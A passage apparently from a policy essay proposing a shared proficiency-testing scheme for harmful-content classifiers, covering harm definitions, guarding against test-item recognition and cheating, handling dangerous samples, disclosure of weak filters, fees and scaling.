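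Different definitions of harm are harder to handle. Thompson allows different assigned values for different methods only when clearly necessary, because results with different answer keys are difficult to compare. The organiser could label every item under two or three published definitions and let each deployer choose one before the round. For example, one definition could allow memoirs of recovery while another prohibits them. The organiser should report a separate score for items on which the panel remains split.

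If 40 customers send the same unfamiliar message in one week, a provider might recognise it as a test item and give it special treatment. Giving deployers different items and spreading them over several days would make this harder, but not impossible. To check for special treatment, the organiser can compare recall on the common items with recall on similar items that went to one deployer each, much as a deployer checks its sealed reserve. Deployers could cheat too, for instance by having staff read the items before the software decides. The laboratory rules on routine handling should therefore apply to deployers, and whoever ran the test should provide a signed statement.

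Some harmful material is too private, dangerous or illegal to send around. Thompson requires organisers to consider the hazards of their samples and warn anyone at risk. For self-harm, the organiser could write new messages instead of copying users' posts, then check that classifiers respond to them as they do to real ones. It could also send items directly to a deployer's test system so staff don't have to read them. Hartmann and colleagues published only record identifiers and scores for Perspective, but a deployer needs the text to test its filter. A scheme couldn't distribute images of child sexual abuse, so the organiser should state clearly that the results don't cover them.

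Published results could show attackers which filters are weak. Laboratory schemes identify participants only by code, and Thompson recommends new random codes for each round. Participants may publish their own results but not comparisons with others. The scheme could protect deployers in the same way, but hiding the providers' names would defeat much of its purpose, since customers need to know which classifier has changed. A reasonable compromise is to alert members and the provider immediately, then publish results by provider and category a few weeks later. The organiser would have to vet its members, because an attacker could join to get the alerts. Some risk would remain, but attackers can already test a filter by posting different wordings, while most deployers cannot find out what other customers see.

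Small companies may be unable to afford the fees. Taking part requires little work, since sending 125 harmful and 1,000 harmless items of 50 tokens each would take less than six minutes at OpenAI's first-tier rate limit. Preparing and labelling the items costs more, but that cost hardly depends on the number of members. If the scheme costs $300,000 a year, 30 members would pay $10,000 each, and 300 would pay $1,000 each. Fees could also depend on a member's size. US laboratory certificates, for example, have eleven fee bands based on the number and range of tests.

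Expanding the scheme from 30 members to 300 would be difficult. Thompson warns that high costs discourage participation and make a scheme less effective. Hartmann and colleagues add that research grants usually end long before the need for maintenance does, but they do not estimate the cost of shared infrastructure. Deployers would also join voluntarily, unlike US laboratories, which must take part to keep their certificates. The first to join would probably be those that already test their filters carefully, so their average results would make the industry look safer than it is.
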